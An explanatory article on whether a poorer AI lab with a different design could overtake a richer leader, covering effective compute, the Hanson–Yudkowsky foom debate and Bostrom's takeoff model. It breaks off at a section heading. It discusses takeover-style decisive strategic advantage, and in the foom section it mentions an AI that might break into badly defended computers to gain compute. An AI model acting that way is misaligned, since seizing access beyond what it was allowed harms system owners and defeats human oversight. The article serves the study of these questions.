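# Could a rival lab with a different AGI design overtake a better-resourced leader?

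## What overtaking means, and why the speed of takeoff matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Several companies, most in the United States and China, are trying to build one. They differ in budget and in how they build their systems. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single team with a better design could outpace everyone else. A narrower question is still open, which is whether a lab that is both behind and poorer could pass a well-funded leader because its AI works differently.

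Some definitions of AGI demand more than others, which affects who counts as first. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) asks for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), asks for autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, separates "minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he estimates that full AGI will arrive three to six years after minimal AGI, which is long enough for another lab to take the lead.

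A lab is any organisation that develops AGI systems. Its resources are computing power (compute), money, researchers and data. Its design is the AI system's architecture and training method. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any lab has reached. The lab at the frontier is the leader, and any lab behind it is a follower. Outsiders cannot always tell where the frontier is, because labs have new models in-house before they release them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of competing AI firms, a longer delay before release lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

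Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, used different ranges. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the book, lists them as minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow. Bostrom also coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. People care who leads in AI mostly because a lead could turn into such an advantage.

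### Effective compute and the condition for overtaking

Researchers have found that the performance of trained models rises fairly predictably as training compute grows. These regularities, called scaling laws, describe past training runs and are not guaranteed to hold for future ones. Each further step of improvement requires multiplying the compute.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates that ten times the training compute multiplies the odds of success on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

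A better design gets more out of the same chips. Researchers measure the combined effect of chips and design as effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method reaches the old level of capability with a sixth of the compute, a lab that uses it has in effect six times as many chips. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has studied takeoff speeds, gives the example that one computing operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

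Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute and a rival has 2. If the rival's design is 4 times as efficient as the leader's, its compute is equivalent to 8 of the leader's units, and the rival stays behind. If the design is 6 times as efficient, its compute is equivalent to 12 units, and the rival overtakes the leader. The break-even point is 5, because the leader has 5 times the compute. In general, a rival overtakes the leader when its advantage in efficiency exceeds the leader's advantage in compute.

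If the leader then copies the design, it has 10 × 6 = 60 effective units against the rival's 12, restoring its five-to-one advantage. Suppose the leader's original 10 units gave a score of 50 percent. On the estimate from Mertens and colleagues, the rival's 12 would score about 52 percent and the leader's 60 about 65. So the rival leads narrowly for a while and then falls well behind, unless its design is far better than break-even or the leader is slow to copy it.

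The example treats the efficiency multiplier as fixed, but it often changes with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older architecture, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's report of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute. A leader that copies such a design gets more than 60 units out of it. The experiments were tiny compared with commercial training runs, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends.

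Effective compute also fails as a measure if a new design can do something that the old one could not do with any amount of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that better algorithms sometimes bring qualitatively new capabilities as well as savings. A rival with such a design would pass the leader no matter how many more resources the leader had. Open Philanthropy's study excludes this case because it assumes that AGI comes from improving and scaling up current methods.

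### What the rival's advantage depends on

How much the rival's 12 units are worth depends on how large design advantages get, how long they stay exclusive, and whether the leader's resources also speed up discovery.

Comparing the advantage with the ordinary pace of progress gives a sense of its size. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 2 to 6 times a year. At that pace, the sixfold advantage in the example amounts to a head start of one to two and a half years. Epoch AI's best guess is faster, about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, the head start would be about nine months.

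Differences between developers can be much larger than sixfold. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. They found that these differences matter much less at the frontier, where higher compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance. Over the period they studied, the training compute of the top model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, which outweighed every other factor. But the 61-fold figure covers whatever a developer does better apart from using more compute or releasing later, including training on the outputs of stronger models. The largest advantage in the data belongs to Microsoft, whose small Phi models relied heavily on machine-generated text, so some of what looks like superior design may have come from the leaders' models.

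Advances in AI have tended not to stay exclusive to one lab for long. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), points out that Google published the transformer in 2017 and that OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to take the lead. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about the method. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

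Copying still takes time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) observes that even a lab that knew a competitor's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The article is discussing poor labs that copy rich ones, but the point also applies when a rich lab copies a poor one. The rival in the example therefore keeps its lead until the leader has learned the method and retrained.

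Discovering better designs takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) stresses that researchers have to run experiments to develop and validate an idea. Epoch AI finds that AI labs spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, and that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed many of the most notable innovations. A lab with little compute will also find it harder to recognise designs whose advantages appear only at scale.

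However, a shortage of chips pushes a lab toward risky ideas that save compute, while a lab with an enormous training run has more to lose if an untested idea fails. Epoch AI judges overall that labs with a tenfold disadvantage in compute probably cannot make it up, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. The condition in the example is therefore demanding, because the rival has to find a design several times better than the leader's while running fewer experiments.

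### How speed and competition affect each other

How much a rival gains from the time before the leader copies it depends on how fast AI is advancing. If takeoff lasts ten years, a follower three months behind goes through nearly all of it alongside the leader, but if it lasts two weeks, the leader finishes before the follower starts. This is why Bostrom compared the length of takeoff with the gap between projects.

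Speed can also change within a takeoff. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the progression from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure Gan adopts from a published scenario. Because better AI speeds up AI research in the model, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. A three-month lead therefore matters little at the start of this takeoff but covers half the scale at the end.

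A lead of that size might not be decisive. Commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the changes surprised most of the world. If changes were slower, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

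Competition in turn speeds up takeoff, because a lab that fears losing its place puts more of its compute into making AI more capable and is less willing to wait. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that three racing labs get through takeoff in 18 months, and calculates that a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would stretch it to 69 months. That result depends heavily on another assumption, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which makes delay very valuable, so the direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size.

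*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some behavioural evidence for this. Participants played a stylised race in which the unsafe option was faster, and those who were behind favoured it more. A laboratory game is very different from a company's decision-making, but the incentive is similar.

The two effects can reinforce each other. When Gan shortens the takeoff to less than about 13 months and leaves the labs' sensitivity to the contest unchanged, the labs race even faster. Expectations alone may start the process. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that worry about a rival gaining a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. However, Arbel and Tokson argue that faster progress by the leader often speeds up followers too, since each advance shows them what is possible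 and gives them something to copy.

### Passing, staying close and falling behind

A follower may pass the leader, stay close behind, or fall further and further behind. People often take evidence for one of these outcomes as evidence for another. For example, DeepSeek's R1 showed that a follower could reach the leader's level within months. This is a reason to expect followers to stay close, but R1 did not put DeepSeek ahead.

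Copying can help a follower stay close to the leader but not pass it, because once the two are level there is nothing left to copy. Epoch AI argues that imitation and training on a stronger model's outputs mainly help a lab catch up, and that only its own innovations can put it in front. In Gan's equations for rival countries, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods, and diffusion shrinks as the gap closes. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to reach a leader that stopped, because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion. If the leader keeps advancing at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, the follower never passes it.

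It is harder to tell whether a follower is staying close or falling behind, because the answer depends on whether the gap is measured in months or in capability. A follower that stays exactly three months behind throughout Gan's 18-month takeoff trails by about 4 percent of the capability scale three months in, but by about half at the end. Most measurements of the gaps between real labs are in months, so a steady gap is less reassuring when progress is accelerating than when its pace is constant.

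A follower can improve every year and still fall further behind. Sytsma, writing for RAND, distinguishes a temporary first-mover lead, which imitation and investment wear away, from a lead that reinforces itself. In the second case, the leader's better AI attracts more use and income, which pays for more chips and further improvements to its AI. Of two equal leads, one can therefore shrink while the other grows, depending on whether diffusion of the technology or the leader's reinvestment is stronger.

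## 2008 to 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one better design could outrun everyone

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff in a series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. They debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains the posts and a transcript of the in-person debate. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast jump in which one AI becomes far more capable than anything else. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not exist in 2008, so the two discussed a small research team as the likely winner of the race to AGI, sometimes just a few people with a computer in a basement.

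Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, and that the economy could then grow much faster than it does now. But Yudkowsky expected one project to pass the rest of the world combined, while Hanson expected many developers to improve together, with none of them far in front. If Yudkowsky is right, a poorly funded lab with an unusual design can win outright, provided the design is the right one, but if Hanson is right, the lab will probably lose to developers who build on one another's work.

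### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden lead

Yudkowsky's argument starts with an AI that can rewrite its own algorithms and could use each improvement to find the next one. Humans, by contrast, have improved their knowledge and tools for thousands of years with brains that hardly changed. Yudkowsky compared the AI's self-improvement to reinvesting interest. If a $100 bond pays $10 a year, an owner who spends the payments collects $300 over 30 years, while one who reinvests them at the same rate gains about $1,645. Reinvested interest grows exponentially because its growth depends on what has already accumulated (dy/dt = my), whereas the total collected without reinvesting grows in a straight line (y = mt).

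A bond's interest rate stays the same, but a smarter AI would also get better at finding improvements, so its growth could be faster than exponential. Yudkowsky did not think that equations like these could predict the course of a takeoff, but he drew a rougher conclusion, which he illustrated with a nuclear chain reaction. The process dies out if each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement, and explodes if it leads to slightly more than one. Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could modify its own rules, and it made a few useful changes to itself before its progress stalled. Yudkowsky thought that a later AI would cross the threshold of one, and that steady, moderate growth was unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

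Hanson found this mathematics unpersuasive. In a real economy, dozens of things speed each other up, and the economy as a whole still usually grows at a steady exponential rate. A model that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can easily produce explosive growth. Real explosive growth would require feedback much stronger than everything that holds it back.

Yudkowsky thought the feedback also depended on a small number of deep insights into how thinking works. At Jane Street he guessed that researchers were about ten major insights away from being able to build a mind, and he gave the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of a major insight. When Hanson asked how many such insights would let a machine in a basement outcompete everyone else, Yudkowsky said one or two might be enough.

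In 2008, Hanson had calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together make it about a million times as effective (2 to the 20th power). He thought even this would be nowhere near enough for one small project to overtake the world. With only ten insights, each would have to make the system about four times as effective to reach the same total. But the two men were partly counting different things, because Yudkowsky's ten insights were what humans needed to get a mind running at all, and he expected the machine to make further discoveries itself.

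Yudkowsky also thought that such a team would need very little hardware. He estimated, very roughly, that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a human's, and that perhaps a 1996 desktop could too. He thought the AI could later rent more computers or break into badly defended ones. If he had been right, a leader with five times the compute would have had almost no advantage, because the poorer lab would already have had enough.

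A small team could gain from secrecy as well. Yudkowsky suggested that the winners might combine five insights of their own with ten from published research, while everyone else had only the published ten. Hanson answered that secrets leak in every industry, so teams seldom get very far ahead. Yudkowsky countered that the US National Security Agency does keep its secrets.

### Six reasons to expect large insights, and Hanson's replies

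Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) wrote that the answer depends on how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He used "architecture" to mean the most important and least modular features of a system, as opposed to its "content", the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it accumulates. He listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful architectural insights, and answered each.

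| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests a common factor behind intelligence. | Clever people marrying each other, abilities that support one another, or general brain chemistry could explain this. There is little reason to think that people with high IQs have a piece of architecture that others lack. |
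| Humans make many specific errors in reasoning. | Any mind has to trade reliability against speed and cost, and it is unclear how much these errors hurt people in real choices. Cheaper computing will buy more reliability without any new architecture. |
| Humans completely dominated chimpanzees, their close relatives. | Humans won by accumulating insights through culture. Language made culture precise enough to build on, and chimpanzees could not copy it. |
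| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society. | People with low IQs cannot do top scientific work either, and they have the same architecture as everyone else. Chimpanzees fail even at simple jobs because nobody has domesticated them. |
| The invention of science brought progress in many different fields. | Science needed enough people in communication with each other. It did not need a change in the brain. |
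| Researchers working on AGI concentrate on architecture and share little content. | They are a small community, and most AI researchers collect small insights. Universities also discourage the large team projects that would combine a lot of content. |

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees matters most, because it shows a modest change followed by total dominance in a real case. Yudkowsky pointed out that the two species share about 95 percent of their DNA, have almost the same brain areas, and diverged only about five million years ago. He concluded that a small change in design can have enormous effects.

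Even if he was right about the cause, the case is a poor guide to competition between labs, because chimpanzees could not study human brains and adopt the improvement. By contrast, Hanson estimated that farming spread roughly half through farmers taking over territory and half through other people copying and interbreeding with them. A rival AI lab is much more like the farmers' neighbours than like chimpanzees, since it can hire the leader's staff and read its papers. A large insight therefore gives a lasting lead only if others cannot copy it in time.

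Yudkowsky emphasised that computers are much faster than neurons and that software is easier to modify than a brain. Hanson did not think these advantages could put one team ahead of the others, since every competing team would have them.

That holds if the teams get there at the same time, but a benefit that everyone will eventually have can still be decisive for whoever has it first. Yudkowsky argued that the first working AI would initially be competing with human researchers. If it thought a million times as fast as a person (an illustration, not a forecast), it would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. A rival one month behind would give the leader the equivalent of about 83,000 years.

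Before the debate, 45 audience members supported Yudkowsky's side of the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it, with many more people undecided. Hanson said the result was probably weak evidence of how well he had argued, because people who argue contrarian positions usually gain votes.

### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool. It would develop tools that helped improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computers, yet his team did not become radically more productive. It lost most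 of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved Engelbart's project, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the project failed because Engelbart's better tools did not speed up his engineering enough to produce the next round of tools. On either explanation, having a good design early did not make up for starting from a small base.

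Hanson thought that minds resemble cities in this respect. New York is valuable because of countless details that suit one another, and nobody could build a better city in the desert from a brilliant new theory and expect the population to move there. In *Debating Yudkowsky* he gave five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare:

- Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small steps. Innovations that are useful across a wide range of tasks are rarer, and intelligence covers nearly every mental task.
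- The rise of humans, farming and industry all seem to have depended on better ways to spread innovations.
- Older AI researchers tend to recognise each new architecture as a rearrangement of earlier ones.
- Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI lacked knowledge more than it lacked architecture.
- Most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

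Hanson argued in *Shared AI Wins*, a post of December 2008, that new technologies first appear in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail, and then converge on a few that work. Companies that adopt the common standard can use one another's parts and improvements, while those that keep an odd standard tend to become marginal. Hanson expected AI to develop in this way once it had paying customers, with most progress coming from accumulated shared content. One project could hardly get far ahead of such an industry, because it would have to outpace everyone else's combined contributions.

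Leaks would narrow the gaps further. At Jane Street, Hanson imagined a team and its competitors each having thirty insights that the other lacked. The team's overall lead might then be small even though it had many secrets. He accepted that the situation would be different if a single insight mattered more than all the others, since one team could easily have it first.

Hanson even described a technology that would behave like this. Whole-brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer. An almost correct model would be useless, but a working one would be as capable as a person, and its owner could copy it. If computers were already cheap by then, the first team to succeed could suddenly run a great many copies. Hanson thought computers were relatively unlikely to be cheap at that point, but the example shows that his argument depends on gradual progress,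 because competitors can learn little from a design that is worthless until it is finished.

Hanson and Yudkowsky nearly agreed on what makes the winner of a technological race much better than the rest. In November 2008 Hanson listed unequal resources, earlier wins that make the next one easier, and products whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Shared standards and leaks have the opposite effect. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added that results vary more when competitors' designs differ more. This gives a poor lab a reason to try a different design. If it copies a richer leader's design, it will almost certainly do worse, while a different one gives it a wider range of possible results, including a small chance of a very good one.

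### Whether different AIs can exchange what they know

If progress comes from sharing, it matters a great deal whether AIs with different designs can share anything. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, another post from December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that they mostly could not. A programmer building a chess program could get a database of past games, but could not plug in another program's understanding of chess. It was easier to give the new program the data and let it learn from scratch.

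Yudkowsky thought this would be hard even for two AIs running the same code. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own internal concept of it and build further ideas on that concept, so their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Different architectures would make the problem worse and extend it to code improvements, because a change that helps one system may make no sense in another. General insights would be easier to share, but an AI that could understand one and apply it to itself could already do AI research, and Yudkowsky expected takeoff to have started by then. One AI's gains would therefore not spread to the others.

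Hanson answered in *Shared AI Wins* that Yudkowsky was describing a young field. He argued that researchers neglected compatibility because they were writing papers rather than selling products, and that commercial developers would have strong reasons to agree on standards.

A poor lab with an unusual design has both an advantage and a disadvantage whether exchange is easy or difficult. If exchange is difficult, the lab has to learn everything for itself, but a richer leader also has trouble copying its discoveries. If exchange is easy, the lab can use everyone else's work, but the leader can adopt the lab's design and apply more compute to it, which is how the leader regained its five-to-one advantage in the earlier example. Hanson's picture of converging standards is worse for the lab than either case, because exchange is easy for everyone who uses the common design and hard for the outsider.

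### Later evidence on compute and architecture

Computing power turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky expected. Many people date the current era of AI to AlexNet, a 2012 neural network for recognising images. Neural networks were an old idea, but AlexNet's developers used graphics chips to train a much larger one than usual in about a week. From then until 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. This fits Hanson's remark about applying old methods more vigorously.

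In December 2008 Yudkowsky mocked several plans for building AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural network on it, which is close to what the leading labs later did. He thought hoping for success without insight was a bad habit, though he did not say such plans could never work.

Yudkowsky has since attributed the reliance on compute to the limitations of researchers; better ones, in his view, would have needed much less of it. Some of his defenders argue similarly that researchers in 2008 would still have had to invent the transformer if they had been sent today's chips, but might have got a long way on their own computers if they had been sent today's papers. Nobody can test this. A much more efficient design may exist, but a poor lab that has not found one still has to pay for the same amount of compute.

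Others defend the desktop estimate by noting that a laptop can run a modern language model. But those models are considerably weaker than the best ones of their time, and Yudkowsky's basement team would also have had to train its system, which takes far more compute than running it.

Hanson also made a bad prediction about neural networks, though people mention it less often. In *Shared AI Wins* he called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Developers later built language models by something close to that process, training a fairly simple architecture on an enormous amount of text. Hanson could reply that human writing is the kind of rich content he had in mind, not raw data, but he had not expected a machine to absorb so much of it with so little hand-built structure.

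The transformer partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The same basic design works for text, images and speech, so at least one architectural insight proved very widely useful. Yudkowsky later said that Hanson's view left no room for a system as simple and general as GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. But in the original debate, Yudkowsky had not clearly predicted that simple architectures would generalise so well. He had said that an AI able to replace a person in a demanding job would also be able to learn many other jobs. He had also said that few insights were missing, but a machine based on a few insights can still be complicated, as a rocket is.

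After Google published the transformer, most of the field converged on it, as Hanson had predicted for successful technologies. In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky had assumed that a large insight would also give its discoverer a large lead. The transformer was a large insight, but Google lost the lead to another lab.

People also disagree about what produced the improvements that followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as the result of many small advances over GPT-3, which fits Hanson's view. Others think most of the difference came from more compute, plus one or two real ideas and a lot of engineering. Neither account resembles a breakthrough by a small team in a basement. OpenAI kept most of the details of GPT-4 secret, so outsiders can't settle the question by inspecting it.

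### Cyc and the value of content

The clearest verdict in Yudkowsky's favour concerns Cyc, the project Lenat began after Eurisko. Lenat's staff entered common-sense facts by hand, in a logical notation, hoping the system would eventually know enough to learn for itself. In 2008 Hanson thought this was a reasonable approach, and that serious AI projects might well import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. He proposed replacing all the English words in the system with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess computer would play just as well, but he expected that Cyc could do almost nothing. Hanson objected that a person could not hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word with a random symbol.

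By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or content of the wrong kind. Language models later outperformed it at nearly everything without using its database. Lenat's company kept some customers, who value being able to check each step of the system's reasoning, but Cyc did not become the foundation for general AI.

Content may still be important despite the failure of Cyc. Language models depend on a large share of everything people have written, and developers work hard to choose and mix the text. Yudkowsky has pointed instead to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to progress quickly without much content. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game that is more complicated than Go and hides part of the map from each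 player, began by imitating human players.

Even if content is essential, it protects established developers only when newcomers cannot get it. Hanson imagined knowledge building up slowly inside a large industry, while Yudkowsky, at Jane Street, imagined an AI that downloaded what it needed from the internet. Language model training is closer to Yudkowsky's picture, except that humans collect the text and training takes a huge amount of compute. Much of the text is available to any lab, so a newcomer with a different design can start from most of the same written knowledge as the leader.

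### Can two language models pool their knowledge?

Later readers of the debate disagree most sharply about how much AI systems can share with one another. Those who favour Hanson point out that developers often adapt networks that others have trained to represent text or images to new tasks. Developers also attach image-recognition networks to language models to answer questions about pictures, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging the numbers each has learned.

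Such averaging generally works only when both networks began from the same starting point and shared the early part of their training. Large language models that different companies trained separately do not meet this condition. If one model has learned a fact that the other has never encountered, nobody has a simple, reliable way to copy it from the first network into the second. Developers usually train a new model on the combined data instead, as Yudkowsky said they would. One possible reason is that they would gain little from merging, because most large models are trained on much the same text and learn much the same things.

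Both sides can find support here because AIs can share some things more easily than others. The internal contents of a trained network are hard to transfer, especially between different architectures. Methods transfer much more easily, since an improvement to the transformer can help any lab that uses it for language, images or speech. Anything a model can write down transfers most easily. Two models with completely different internal concepts of an apple can both describe it in English, and one can learn from the other's output (distillation). Yudkowsky overlooked this route in his argument about the apple, although it transfers only what the model producing the output can express.

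A lab with an unusual design is therefore less isolated than Yudkowsky expected. It can train on the same text as its competitors and on the outputs of their models, but it cannot reuse their trained networks, and improvements specific to the transformer may not help it. A leader that wants to copy the unusual design likewise has to train a new model instead of upgrading the one it has.

### The disputed question of a local takeoff

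Most of the evidence so far comes from years in which humans did nearly all AI research. Yudkowsky's main claim was about what happens once an AI can do that research itself, so the importance of compute in the 2010s does not refute it. In 2008 he accepted that it would count against him to some degree if programmers pushed an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability while the AI contributed little to its own improvement. He considered this unlikely, but the rise of language models looked a good deal like it.

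He ruled out more firmly the possibility that programmers would push the AI past the level of a very smart human and it would then keep improving smoothly, without ever understanding its own workings or setting off an intelligence explosion. Only the most recent systems are capable enough to begin to test that claim.

Hanson's forecast of an industry that advances together has held up so far, but it too depends on conditions that may change. An audience member at Jane Street asked whether a single winner becomes more likely if AI takes less time to go from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Both men said yes, all else being equal. Hanson added that this time should be judged against how fast the rest of the world is moving, so a year is a long time if the world economy is doubling every month. In 2008 he had pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI was visible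 after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that such a takeoff would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was not unprecedented.

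## 2013 to 2014: comparing the length of takeoff with the gap between projects

Two years after the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restated his side as a question about investment. He used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for what an AI gains by using its improvements to find further ones. He also kept his earlier comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The equivalent of k for an AI is how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

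Self-improvement would fizzle out (k below 1) if each gain in performance required exponentially more work than the last, so that w units of work produced only log(w) units of improvement. Using that improvement to do more work would raise the total only slightly, to log(w + log(w)). With k slightly above 1, growth is steady and exponential, as in the world economy, and no single AI matters much next to billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. With k well above 1, the first AI to reach that level improves so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.

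The speed of growth also depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes, because a few of the neutrons emerged late. If all of them had emerged at once, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that improves by rewriting its software can reinvest much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

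Yudkowsky expected high returns, largely because of human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been exponentially harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it did not. He accepted that engineers might find different steps hard, but he would have been astonished if the last one delayed them for long. The fossil record is only indirect evidence about software, and estimates of returns from AI research itself came later.

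High returns are not enough to put one project ahead. Knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, but other countries import the most advanced country's discoveries, so it does not pull away from them. Yudkowsky gave the example of China, whose economy was growing by about 8 percent a year while Australia's grew by 3 percent. He thought that sufficiently high returns would produce a single winner even where knowledge spreads, because a rival seven days behind would have no time to import anything. But he had moved somewhat towards Hanson's view after seeing open-source chess programs improve faster by sharing algorithms.

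He left open whether design or resources would matter more. The advantage would go to the project with the smartest researchers if differences in algorithms were large compared with differences in hardware, and otherwise to the project with the most computing power. He also expected that checking every self-modification for safety would slow a project down, giving a less careful rival a significant advantage even if the careful project had more hardware and better researchers.

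### Bostrom's rate equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the problem in a simple form:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the AI itself, from the project that owns it and from the rest of the world. Bostrom's argument then runs as follows:

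1. An AI that reaches human level attracts more researchers, money and computing power, so optimization power rises.
2. Recalcitrance probably stays level or falls, because the project can buy more computers and the AI can quickly absorb the contents of the internet.
3. The AI eventually contributes more to its own improvement than the project and the outside world combined. Bostrom called this point the crossover.
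4. After crossover, every gain in capability adds to the effort behind the next gain, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises steeply.
5. Takeoff is therefore likely to be fast or moderate. If it is shorter than the gap between the first project and the second, the first finishes before the second begins.

Bostrom illustrated the fourth step mathematically. Suppose that before crossover the outside effort is a constant c and the AI's capability I doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if the AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more capable, so Bostrom set recalcitrance at 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI. At crossover the AI adds as much effort as everyone else, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and capability has grown a thousandfold just before 18 months after crossover. If recalcitrance were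 constant, the capability of an AI doing all the work itself would grow exponentially, without this sudden acceleration.

The second step has held up least well. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* asked why an AI would not already have read most of the internet by the time it reached human level. Language models did read most of it, long before they could do a researcher's job. The participant also asked why a project would not already have bought any hardware that was cheap and useful. Bostrom had calculated that a project could scale up a system running on a single PC by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, which would greatly help a poor lab whose design needed very little hardware. He acknowledged that the first human-level AI might instead need expensive supercomputers, which would cost more to scale up.

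### A six-month lag in three takeoffs

To estimate the gap between projects, Bostrom looked at six strategically important technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century. The second country succeeded between 1 and 60 months after the first, often with the help of spying and published information. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical.

The importance of a six-month lag depends heavily on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose that takeoff makes an AI a thousand times as capable, that its capability grows at a steady exponential rate, and that both projects follow the same path.

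| Length of takeoff | Where the follower is when the leader finishes | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 25 weeks away from starting | More than 1,000 times |
| One year | Six months into its takeoff | About 32 times |
| Ten years | Nine and a half years into its takeoff | About 1.4 times |

A one-year takeoff is the hardest case to judge, because the outcome depends on how the pace of progress changes during the year. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader six months ahead reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, although the two takeoffs would overlap.

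In his equations, such a lead can grow quickly. A leader six months ahead is only 1.26 times as capable as its follower when it reaches crossover, but about 260 times as capable once its own capability has grown a thousandfold from there. By then, even a follower seven days behind would trail by a factor of ten. These figures depend on recalcitrance continuing to fall, which Bostrom did not expect to last. If growth were exponential instead, a fixed lag would keep the ratio between the two constant.

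Copying by rivals would make it harder for the leader to pull away. Bostrom compared this effect to a headwind, but added that a follower can be too far back to benefit, like a cyclist who has lost the shelter of the riders in front. For example, the leader may have moved to a kind of technology that the follower's systems cannot use. An AI would also leak less information than a company, since it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire.

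### How much of the improvement comes from outside

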